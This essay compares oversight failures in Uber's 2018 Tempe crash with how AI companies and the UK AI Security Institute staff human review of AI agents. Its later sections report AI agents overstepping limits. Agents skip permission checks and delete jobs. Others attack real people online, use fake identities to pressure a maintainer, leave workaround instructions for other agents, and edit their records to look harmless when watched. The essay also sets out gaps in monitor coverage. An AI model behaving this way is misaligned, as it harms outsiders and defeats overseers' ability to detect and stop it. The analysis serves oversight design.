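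On a public road, other people have a stronger claim to protection. Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test, and Uber was relying on one person's attention to protect her. When a brief lapse can kill a stranger, a camera on the driver seems justified if the employer limits what it does with the footage. Software in the car can analyze the driver's gaze and keep only the clips around alerts, a random sample for review, and the last few minutes before a crash. The company can leave out sound, switch the camera off during breaks, delete routine clips after a month, and let operators see their own records. It should also commit in writing not to use the footage to judge attendance or set pay.

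These limits can make crashes harder to investigate. If Uber had kept only short clips, investigators could not have measured where Vasquez looked throughout the drive. A company can reduce this problem by keeping the full recording for a few days and allowing access only after a crash.

A webcam is much harder to justify for people who review agents from a desk. It might film their homes and families, and it would reveal little beyond what a log of what they opened and how long they took already shows. If their decisions take 48 hours to become permanent, the company can also check them after they are made, without monitoring anyone continuously.

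Monitoring can help an employer shift blame to its operators by collecting evidence against them while leaving the shifts long and the automatic brakes off. The best protection is to use the same data to evaluate the working conditions. If most operators' alerts rise sharply after 90 minutes, they need shorter watches, whereas a rise in only one operator's alerts may mean she needs coaching. Managers should have to check the pattern across the whole team before disciplining one person for it, and operators or their union should see it too.

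### Coaching or dismissal

Uber's written policy classed any physical use of a phone while operating a test car as a critical violation, which meant dismissal. Yet Uber dismissed only half of the 18 operators it caught. Some of the other cases may have been milder, but operators have trouble taking a penalty seriously when managers apply it half the time, and they can easily see it as unfair. The phone and disciplinary rules were also part of longer documents, and operators did not sign for either one separately. Uber changed that after the crash.

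Automatic dismissal can make a company less likely to learn about violations. Uber encouraged operators to report themselves and one another, but few people will report a colleague for picking up a phone if he would be fired for it. Supervisors may also avoid watching footage that would force them to fire someone. If every alert counts against an operator, she has a reason to hide her phone from the camera.

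Uber said it used its new gaze monitor as a coaching tool, which makes sense for most alerts because everyone's attention wanders on a long drive. If an operator's attention drifts after an hour, fear of her supervisor won't fix that, but the supervisor can move her break. An operator who props up a phone to watch a show is choosing not to watch the road, and the company should take her out of the driver's seat that day. It can decide whether to retrain or dismiss her once it knows whether she had done it before and whether others on her shift do the same.

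If the company retrains an operator who broke the rule against using her phone, it has to check whether the retraining worked. One review a week is too slow for this. If she goes back to using her phone on one shift in five, a supervisor who reviews all ten of her shifts in the first two weeks has an 89% chance of catching her.

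## Incentives, safety management and outside approval

At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people, but none whose only job was to judge whether its road tests were safe. The head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, did that in addition to running operations. The division also had no formal safety plan that assigned responsibility for assessing specific risks.

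The NTSB blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision on the company's safety culture, the shared values and habits that shape how an organization manages safety. The board's argument depends on the combined effect of several decisions. Switching off the Volvo's automatic braking or removing the second operator might have been tolerable if the other safeguards had been strong, but together they left one person, whom supervisors rarely checked on, as the last line of defense. A safety manager would have had a reason to consider these decisions and the weak supervision together.

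The division had a technical team for system safety, and Uber had another safety team for its ride-hailing business. But according to the NTSB's operations report, no one in the division was in charge of operational safety, which covers matters such as staffing, training and supervision. Uber's company "norms" served as guidance instead. None of the eight norms, which included "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets," mentioned safety.

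Even where Uber had written rules, it did not always follow them. Its policy required drug tests before hiring, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after a crash. But testing varied by location, and only people who started by May 2017 had been tested before they were hired. Rafaela Vasquez joined in June and never took a test. The board treated the missing tests as evidence that managers did not enforce their own policies.

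### What Uber rewarded

Vasquez received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber based the award on professionalism, collaboration, and initiative or ownership. A manager might count careful driving as professionalism, but none of the criteria directly measured whether an operator watched the road. She worked alone for most of that quarter, and apparently nobody reviewed her footage. Uber therefore had little basis for rewarding her attention or noticing that it was slipping.

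The division's own goals may have done more harm. In a 2018 investigation, Business Insider quoted an admission in Uber's safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives." Like other developers, the division had used the distance a car drove without human help as a sign of software quality. That measure counts against a backup operator when she intervenes, even though intervening is her job.

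A company that reports only the average miles per intervention encourages its operators to wait before taking over. Suppose two operators each cover 130 miles and meet the same ten doubtful situations, three of which are dangerous. The first takes over in all ten, so her car averages 13 miles per intervention. The second takes over only in the three dangerous ones, so his car averages about 43. His figure looks much better, but he got it by waiting to see what the car would do in seven situations that could have gone wrong.

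Uber had such a target. 12News, citing the New York Times, reported that Uber's cars were struggling to reach 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, while Waymo's averaged about 5,600 in California. The companies may have counted interventions differently, and they drove on different roads, but a gap that large would worry a manager who wanted to show progress. Uber was also driving far more, with its total test mileage rising from one million in September 2017 to over three million by the time of the crash, according to Business Insider.

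After the crash, Uber's internal audit recommended measuring operators' performance in a way that encouraged safety and attentiveness. A company that runs AI agents can make the same mistake if it rewards a team for the share of tasks its agents finish without a person stopping them. It should instead record whether each reviewer's refusal was justified, and never count a cautious refusal against the reviewer.

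### Warnings before the crash

On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the division's testing operations, emailed a warning to the division's head, Eric Meyhofer, and six other executives and lawyers. In the email, which The Information first reported, he wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage," usually because of the operator or the software.

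According to Corbett's *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (2018), Miller also wrote in the email that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, that several operators did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained, and that Uber rarely fired people for repeated infractions. He urged the division to work on "establishing a culture rooted in safety." He proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

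Miller's figures are hard to compare with the NTSB's. Smart Cities Dive reports his claim that the cars were "hitting things every 15,000 miles." Uber was adding roughly 330,000 test miles a month, which implies about 22 collisions a month, while damage every other day implies about 14. Those estimates are fairly close, but the NTSB lists only 37 crashes and incidents in 18 months, or about two a month. Its list covers cars in autonomous mode, and Miller was probably also counting damage from manual driving. The record only partly supports his account of discipline, since Uber dismissed nine of the 18 operators it caught breaking the phone rule.

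Road.cc reports that Miller was told the situation would be reviewed. Uber could not have retrained the operators in five days, but it could have grounded the cars or put two people in each. Managers had also heard the objection to single operators months earlier. Uber switched to them despite some employees' safety concerns, according to Fortune (2018), which cited the New York Times.

Why leaders pressed on is less certain. Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal documents. Its sources said Meyhofer's team feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project, and wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride planned for around April. The New York Times had separately heard that the Arizona team saw his visit as a critical opportunity, according to Boing Boing (2018). The pressure was probably real, since two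 news organizations reported it from their own sources.

Business Insider makes the more serious allegation that this pressure affected the brakes. In November 2017, a product manager's document called for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's emergency maneuvers. The timing suggests a connection, but the engineers explained in their email that a sudden swerve or stop could cause a crash if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. Uber's concern about false alarms, its reason for the one-second pause before braking, also supports this safety explanation.

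| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Uber moved to one operator so that it could run more cars | Uber's statement to the NTSB | Documented |
| Miller warned executives five days before the crash | The published email | Documented, but his statistics are his own |
| Uber's measures of progress created bad incentives | Uber's safety report, as Business Insider quotes it | Admitted |
| Bonuses for reaching milestones encouraged haste | Several employees; Uber says only a few people had such bonuses and that it has ended them | Partly admitted |
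| Engineers disabled hard braking to please the chief executive | Employees' suspicions and the timing of two emails | Alleged |
| Uber let an employee go because he raised safety concerns | The employee's own account to Business Insider | Alleged |

The documented claims are serious on their own. Whatever their motives, the leaders had received a written warning about operators and a proposal to restore a second operator, but Vasquez was still driving alone on the night of the crash.

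### The four parts of a safety management system

The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, a formal way of managing safety that the Federal Aviation Administration promotes and other industries have adopted. The board found weaknesses at Uber in all four parts of such a system: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion.

At Uber, the person who had to keep the self-driving tests running was also the one who would have had to stop them. A company that deploys AI agents could face the same conflict if the manager who promised a customer faster results also decides how many people review the agents' work. Its safety policy should name somebody outside the product team who must agree before the company gives agents access to live data, loosens an automatic check or cuts the number of reviewers.

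Risk management means deciding whether a change calls for a new safeguard. Uber's software did not fully replace the Volvo braking system, and its tablet replaced only the second operator's logging. Similar gaps can open at a software company when teams make changes separately. Suppose one team lets agents delete customer records without a permission prompt because deletions take 48 hours to become permanent. A month later, another team cuts the delay to an hour to save storage. Each change looks reasonable to the team that makes it, but together they allow a mistaken deletion to become permanent before anybody notices. A shared list showing which safeguards depend on each other would alert the second team.

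Safety assurance means continually checking whether safeguards work. Uber had the cameras to do this, but managers seldom used the footage. Miller also complained that Uber had failed to investigate several accidents promptly, including one in which a car drove onto a sidewalk. For AI agents, assurance would include planting failures to test reviewers and rechecking past approvals. The company should decide in advance what result would make it act. If it plans for reviewers to catch 80% of planted failures and they catch 50%, it could take away the agents' riskiest permissions until the rate recovers. Without such a rule, managers can easily explain away a bad result when a deadline is close.

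Safety promotion covers training and communication. Uber taught its operators the phone rule but did not have them sign a separate acknowledgment of it. Communication also has to run from operators to managers. A former engineer told Business Insider that operators felt their feedback changed nothing. People who review agents will notice problems that no dashboard measures, such as a prompt that always hides the end of a long command, but they will stop reporting these problems if nobody responds. A company could publish a short monthly list of what reviewers reported and what it changed as a result.

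### What Uber changed afterwards

After the crash, Uber ran an internal audit and hired outside consultants to review its safety culture. It then set up a separate safety department under a new head who had extensive experience in safety management. It moved operational safety and operator training into that department, away from the teams that developed and tested the software. The person it hired to lead operational safety came from aviation and had set up a safety management system for a previous employer.

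Uber also gave every employee a way to report a concern and request that testing stop. This would have given Miller a formal channel, but it would have been little better than his email if the same executives could still take a week to answer. Under a stronger rule, a report would stop the activity until the safety department decided to restart it. Letting any worried employee ground the whole fleet would be expensive, so a company might limit the automatic stop to one car, one route or one type of agent action.

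Some reforms were easy to verify. For example, Uber gave the NTSB records showing that it now carried out its drug tests. But in May 2019, five months after the cars had returned to public roads, the safety management system was still at an early stage, and Uber expected full implementation to take four or five years.

That delay was defensible only because Uber had also made immediate changes, including two people in each car, working automatic brakes and a top speed of 25 mph. An AI developer in the same position shouldn't wait for a complete management system before it adds a deletion delay. It should still keep building that system afterward, since the next product manager might remove the deletion delay.

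### Is "safety culture" a cause or a label?

The NTSB acknowledges that safety culture has no single definition. It offers one based on values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies, and quotes an often-cited British one that includes "patterns of behaviour." If culture includes behavior, explaining bad behavior by bad culture is partly circular.

The board's reasoning is circular. The board says that Uber's lack of oversight showed its safety culture to be inadequate, and then that this culture created conditions that included poor oversight. Dekker's objection to circular explanations that blame an operator's "complacency" applies equally to those that blame a company's safety culture.

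Hindsight makes the label more tempting. If ten developers all lack a safety department and one has a fatal crash, investigators will interview that developer's staff, find that it had no such department and call this a cause, even though the other nine also lacked one and had no fatal crash. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, seemed to accept that Uber might not be unusual. In his Senate testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles*, he said that the board remained concerned about the safety culture of the numerous other companies doing similar tests (Sumwalt, 2019).

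Miller's email is the best reply to the objection that these criticisms rely on hindsight, because he called for a better safety culture, pointed to specific problems and suggested a specific remedy before anyone had died. But one email isn't enough to judge how well such warnings predict crashes. Readers know about his only because a crash followed, and worried managers at other companies may have written similar emails that never became news.

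The specific failures explain the Tempe crash better than the label "poor safety culture" does. A working automatic brake would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe, whatever Uber's employees believed about safety. The label is more useful for prediction. A company that skips its own drug tests is probably skipping other checks too, so an inspector who finds one neglected rule should look for more. The label becomes harmful when it hides who decided what. Particular managers removed the second operator from the passenger seat, and investigators should ask what those managers knew and what they expected to happen.

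The case for safety management systems is also less certain than their wide adoption suggests. The NTSB said that Uber's organizational changes might bring the most long-term benefit, but it cited no figures comparing accidents at companies with and without such a system. Comparing a company's incidents before and after adoption could mislead. Suppose a company averages four serious incidents a year, has eight in an unlucky year and responds by adopting a safety management system. It can expect about four the next year even if the system does nothing, and its managers may believe they have halved the risk.

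Uber could not easily have measured an improvement either. If its cars had been hitting something every 15,000 miles, as Miller claimed, they would have needed about 45,000 miles without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen:

e^(−45,000 ÷ 15,000) = 0.05

That would have taken at least 1,800 hours of driving on its one-mile test loop at no more than 25 mph. Even a perfect result could have been due to the lower speed, the second operator or the automatic brakes. A company can learn sooner whether the parts of its system work, for example by measuring how many planted failures its reviewers catch before and after a change.

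### A person in the car was enough for Arizona

Before the crash, nobody outside Uber had to approve its staffing. Arizona's governor had allowed automated vehicle tests by executive order in 2015. A second order, on March 1, 2018, required developers that tested with nobody inside the vehicle to confirm to the state in writing that, among other things, the vehicle could reach a safe condition if its software failed. Uber did not have to do this because its cars always carried an operator.

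Arizona relied on the operator in much the same way as Uber did. Having a person in the car exempted the company from the statement required for driverless cars, and the state did not ask how long she worked or whether anyone checked that she was watching. Even that statement offered limited protection, since the transportation department had no process for verifying it.

The NTSB criticized Arizona for lacking a safety-focused application process before the crash and for not creating one afterwards. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death. But when the board finished its report in November 2019, another developer could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

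The board recommended that Arizona require an application that includes a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts review the application before granting a testing permit. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state and municipal officials, to encourage other states to do the same. At the time, 21 states had no rules on such tests.

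Such an application would have required Uber to disclose that it relied on one operator, had turned off the car's automatic brakes and rarely checked its camera footage. An expert would almost certainly have noticed the combination. But a company can submit a good plan and then ignore it. Uber's written policies banned phones and required drug tests, which would have falsely reassured a reviewer who read nothing else. The state would also need to ask for evidence, such as a log of footage checks, and visit without warning.

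Pennsylvania's experience offers some support for outside review. The state issued testing guidance four months after the crash, and officials told the NTSB that Uber's practices had strongly influenced the guidance. Developers that want to test above 25 mph must put a second person in the front seat or give a single operator enhanced training. All six companies that applied had to provide more information before they got a permit. The reviewers evidently checked the applications, although that doesn't show that they prevented any crashes. The process was voluntary, so it could not stop a developer that chose not to apply.

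California required a permit for testing and had approved 62 developers to test with an operator by January 2019. It also made companies report how often the operator or the system switched off automated driving. The NTSB cites Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk's criticism that this reporting can discourage caution, because a company can improve its numbers by letting the software stay in control for longer. A regulator can create the same bad incentive as a manager who counts interventions. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had tested whether state rules improved safety, and it did not present either state's policy as the best approach.

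### The federal reply

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles, had no standards for automated driving systems. It had published guidance on 12 safety topics and invited developers to submit self-assessments, but it did not require or evaluate them. Only 16 companies had submitted one by the time of the NTSB's report, while 62 had California permits. In its guidance, NHTSA only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring operators was "reasonable and appropriate."

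The NTSB recommended that the agency require a self-assessment from every company that tests on public roads and evaluate whether each plan has adequate safeguards, including safeguards against operator inattention. The NTSB (2019) asked all recipients of its recommendations to reply within 90 days, but it could not compel them to act because it investigates accidents and does not regulate.

On March 6, 2020, NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports mandatory. It said developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information for safety, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to improve transparency. It promised to reconsider when there was more consensus, and asked the board to classify its answers as acceptable.

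NHTSA's objection is reasonable for software but much weaker for staffing. Even the NTSB agreed that it is difficult to set a standard test for how well a car perceives its surroundings. But a federal official didn't need such a test to ask whether a car had one operator or two, whether its automatic brakes worked and how often anybody checked the cameras. NHTSA could have required answers to those questions while experts kept working on the harder ones.

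Uber's strategy is now to offer automated vehicles through other developers, manufacturers and fleet operators, according to its safety guidelines for partners (Uber, 2025). A company in that position depends on other companies' safety practices, as does one that rents an AI agent from a developer. Such a company can write requirements into its contracts, but it also needs the right to see the partner's test results and to stop using the service.

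### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. Article 14 covers how the developer designs the system, and Article 26 covers the organization that uses it.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The developer must enable them, as far as is appropriate, to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice unexpected behavior and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14(5) generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

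Article 14 also names automation bias and says overseers should be able to remain aware of it. Awareness alone will probably achieve little, since most of the Berlin students who had only been warned about their aid still missed its first silent failure. A company could add a slide on automation bias to its training and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything. Because the article requires oversight to be effective, regulators have grounds to ask for more, such as results from planted failures.

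Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Vasquez would have had the first three, since she was a licensed driver who had passed Uber's course and could brake whenever she chose, but Uber did not give her the necessary support. For a recruiter who reviews an AI system's rejections of job applicants, support would have to include enough time. If she has four hours to check 480 rejections, she has 30 seconds for each, however well trained she is.

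The organization must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

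The two articles will also not cover many of the backup operators described so far. An ordinary coding agent usually does not count as high-risk, and the Act leaves self-driving cars mainly to separate vehicle laws. The Act also does not generally require the advance approval that the NTSB wanted from Arizona. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the developer assesses its own compliance before selling the system, and regulators can inspect it afterwards.

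## How AI companies staff the human review of their agents

The EU's oversight rules will not cover most coding agents, so outsiders must rely largely on what an AI company publishes to learn who watches its agents. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both described the software that monitors agents inside their own companies, but they had written much less about the people who answer its alerts.

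### From a flag to a decision to stop

If an agent inside OpenAI opens a store of passwords it has no reason to touch during a coding task, software examines the incident first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before human review: probes that inspect the model's internal activity, a model that acts as reviewer, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

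An earlier post, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives the time limits. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the flag is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

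| Step | What the August post discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the action | Which models and tasks it monitors | How many dangerous actions it misses |
| The system sends an alert | A 30-minute target | How often OpenAI meets the target |
| People receive the alert | Three teams, for the most serious alerts | How many people are on call, and who covers nights and weekends |
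| They judge it | A 30-minute limit | What they see, and how long they usually take |
| They stop the agent | The teams should pause the activity if in doubt | Who makes the decision, who can overrule it, and what happens if nobody answers |

Under the rule, a team that can't decide about one of these alerts is supposed to pause the work, whereas a tired engineer can clear a permission prompt by approving it.

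If OpenAI meets both targets, up to an hour can pass between the automatic flag and the pause. That is soon enough to interrupt an agent that spends a night gaining access to other systems, but not to prevent something like the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds. In that case, the people on call could only have limited the damage afterward.

OpenAI says its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, but doesn't say how many people it takes. Keeping one person from each of the three teams awake and on duty around the clock would take about 15 employees. Having staff on call from home would take fewer, but someone woken by a page at 3 a.m. will spend part of her 30 minutes finding her laptop and working out what the agent was doing.

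OpenAI had few alerts to review when it last gave figures. In *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, Ellis (2026) reports that the company had monitored tens of millions of agent sessions over five months. About 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or some 46 a week, needed human review, and none reached the highest level. The number has probably grown, because OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to more training runs and tests. Even so, a few alerts a day should not cause approval fatigue. Lack of practice is a more likely problem, since someone on call for the most serious alerts could have gone all five months without one. A page would wake her, so she would not have to stay vigilant, but unless OpenAI held drills, the first time she ever paused a training run might be in a real emergency.

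### About 50 cases a week at Anthropic

Anthropic's reviewers see about as many cases. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, describes a filter that removes false alarms and each week passes about 50 records of agents' work to researchers for manual review. If each review took an hour, the work would occupy little more than one full-time person. The post doesn't specify how many researchers review the records, how soon they read them or whether they can stop an agent themselves.

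Hiring more reviewers would do little about what never reaches the filter. One of Anthropic's two monitors reads only the model's output, and it covers all output that includes extended reasoning and comes from the most common agent software. The other also reads the request that led to the output, but it covers only a sample. The last column below assumes that the software samples each request independently.

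| Internal traffic | Share the second monitor reads | Chance that it reads at least one of 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | Over 99.9% |
| Other direct requests involving tools | 0.2% | 18% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently | 2% at most |

For the traffic in the middle row, this monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of reading a single dangerous action by an agent. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cybersecurity incidents behind the company's higher risk rating all happened in that traffic. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

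Some agents were not monitored at all. One Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs. People found out about the deletion because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

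Other incidents also took time to discover. According to a news summary on the trading platform Webull, Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task, and their operators learned of it only from a manual review three days later. The earliest of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Greg Casar. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began the review that found the incident.

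Reviewers could not have searched those records by hand. Anthropic's assessment of the incidents describes a first scan that flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At three minutes per transcript, human review would have taken 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work for one person. The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. That is somewhat reassuring, though a model was checking the work of other models from the same company.

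Anthropic has since given software more authority to stop an agent. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That person no longer has to stop the agent in time and can take as long as she needs to decide whether it may start again. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that some high-risk training environments remain paused until someone can review them manually.

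### METR's judgment

METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

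The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They did not watch anyone handle an alert. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, although it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Their judgment on monitoring deserves weight mainly because they had seen the examples withheld from the public report. Someone who reads only the public version will probably overestimate how good the monitoring is.

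Outside researchers have also tested monitoring systems and found weaknesses, as Rein and Kaufman (2026) did at OpenAI in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

### What the customer has to staff

A company that builds a product on one of these models can't leave the monitoring to the developer. OpenAI offers such customers a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. But according to OpenAI's instructions for the service, *Misalignment monitoring*, the review happens after the fact, so a harmful action may be complete before the service detects it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. Some kinds of request trigger an alert but no automatic stop, and the service doesn't cover one older interface.

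The alerts go to a system that the customer runs. The customer's software uses the identification number in each alert to look up a category of concern, which sometimes comes without a reason. A person then has to use the customer's own records to compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. A company that sends the alerts to a chat channel nobody reads on Saturdays has no human review that day.

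*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a simple prototype that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, built to divide this work. A small AI model checked each action an agent proposed and approved the routine 90%, while anything sensitive went to a person through Slack. If an engineer's agents request 200 decisions a day and each takes three minutes to review properly, this cuts the engineer's review time from ten hours to one.

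Vorwerck doesn't report how many dangerous actions the small model let through, who answered the Slack messages or what the agent did while it waited. Zhou shelved the prototype when Anthropic released auto mode, whose classifier later caught many more dangerous commands than people did in the company's study. He now runs three or four agents at once and checks on them when he needs to. One worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes. The human review came the next morning, when he read the results, which is reasonable only if the agent can't do anything overnight that he can't reverse.

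Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, so it had little reason to include a customer with a bad experience. They are more informative about what engineers still check themselves. Zhou has Claude review colleagues' code for him, but he reads each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, at the payroll company Gusto, checks every action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen, at Garner Health, doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages to other people. All three keep control over actions that affect someone else or are hard to undo.

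### The UK test in July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident in a test that nobody had been assigned to watch. Its *Incident Report* describes the test, a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network that AISI ran 122 times with several models. Staff had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities.

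In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions on the live internet directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then used fake identities it had created to press the project's maintainer to approve it.

AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on Saturday, July 25. The following Tuesday morning, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Its incident report does not mention whether anyone was on duty over the weekend.

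The response was fast, so a larger on-call team would have helped AISI very little. AISI lost up to three days because nothing had alerted the team. Meanwhile, the last line of defense was the project's maintainer, who did not work for AISI and did not know they were part of its safety arrangements. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

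AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding finer controls on that access. It is also introducing live monitoring that can flag or block an action. It is adding more checks that agents can solve a task by the intended route, because some agents had wrongly concluded that they could not. The announced changes do not cover staffing, although someone will have to respond to the monitor's flags, including on weekends.

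### How far the comparison with Tempe goes

| | Tempe, March 2018 | UK test, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic safeguard switched off | The Volvo's emergency braking | The developers' safeguards against cyber misuse |
| How the test could reach outsiders | A public road | Open internet access |
| Who was watching | One operator, who looked down for a third of the drive | General security monitoring, with nothing specific to the test |
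| When someone responded | 0.02 seconds before impact | Minutes after the alert, but up to three days after the activity began |
| Last line of defense | The operator | A stranger who maintained a software project |
| Assumption that nobody rechecked in time | One person could do the work of two | Internet access was still an acceptable risk |
| Harm | Elaine Herzberg's death | None that AISI found |
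| Main changes | Two people per car, working brakes, a gaze monitor | Tighter internet access, live monitoring, better task checks |

Uber and AISI each switched off an automatic safeguard for a technical reason and did not replace it with a reliable one. Uber's staffing failure was to give one person the job of watching and rarely check whether she did it, while AISI's was to give nobody the job. With no operator to blame, AISI wrote mainly about the test's design in its report. The NTSB might also have written more about Uber's design if nobody had been in the driver's seat.

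The comparison is weakest on speed. An attentive driver on Mill Avenue had about two seconds to act, whereas AISI could have interrupted its agents at many points over three days. AISI needed software that raised an alarm and a person who had to answer it, rather than the constant watching that Uber needed.

The harm was also easier to reverse. The maintainer could reject the code, and AISI later worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind. If the maintainer had accepted the code, other people might have installed it before anybody noticed, and removing it would not have undone the theft of a password.

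An AI agent can make other agents more dangerous by leaving messages for them to find. In the UK test, one agent left public instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. An Uber operator had only one car to watch, and other cars could not affect it this way. If a company decides how many reviewers to schedule by assuming that agents get into trouble independently, it will have too few when one agent's workaround spreads to the others.

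The Tempe software also drove the same way whether or not Vasquez was looking, but an AI agent may act differently when it is watched. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI could not be certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. In one of Anthropic's incidents, according to the letter from Rep. Casar's office, Mythos 5 recognized that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Good behavior in front of a reviewer is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a car, and reviewers also need a record that the agent can't edit.

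### What an outside assessor should ask for

A company with working human review will already have most of the records below. If it has to create them for the assessor, its review may not be working.

| Question | Record to ask for | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop an agent? | The names on call, and a log of every stop in the past six months | Reviewers need a product manager's consent, or nobody has ever stopped one |
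| Who was on duty at 3 a.m. last Sunday? | The roster, with the times of each page and reply | A shared inbox or chat channel that nobody has to answer |
| How long does a dangerous action go unseen? | Times of the action, the flag, the first human look and the stop, for the last 20 alerts | The company starts the clock at the alert |
| What happens if nobody answers? | The result of a drill in which staff left a page unanswered | The agent carries on |
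| Which agents does the monitoring miss? | A list of all agents, what each can reach and the share of its actions that software checks | The company learned of an agent from the damage it did |
| How heavy is the reviewers' load? | Weekly alerts, minutes per case and the backlog | Alerts have doubled, but neither the staff nor the backlog has grown |
| How many dangerous actions do reviewers catch? | Results of planted failures, along with refusals of harmless requests | An approval rate or a training certificate |
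| Which safeguards are off at the moment? | A list of exceptions, each with a reason, an expiry date and a signature from outside the product team | An exception that somebody approved for an older model |
| Can an agent alter what the reviewer reads? | Access rights to the logs, and a comparison with separate network records | Reviewers rely on the agent's own summary |
| What changed after the last incident? | Each change, with its date and the result of a retest | The company retrained or dismissed one person and changed nothing else |
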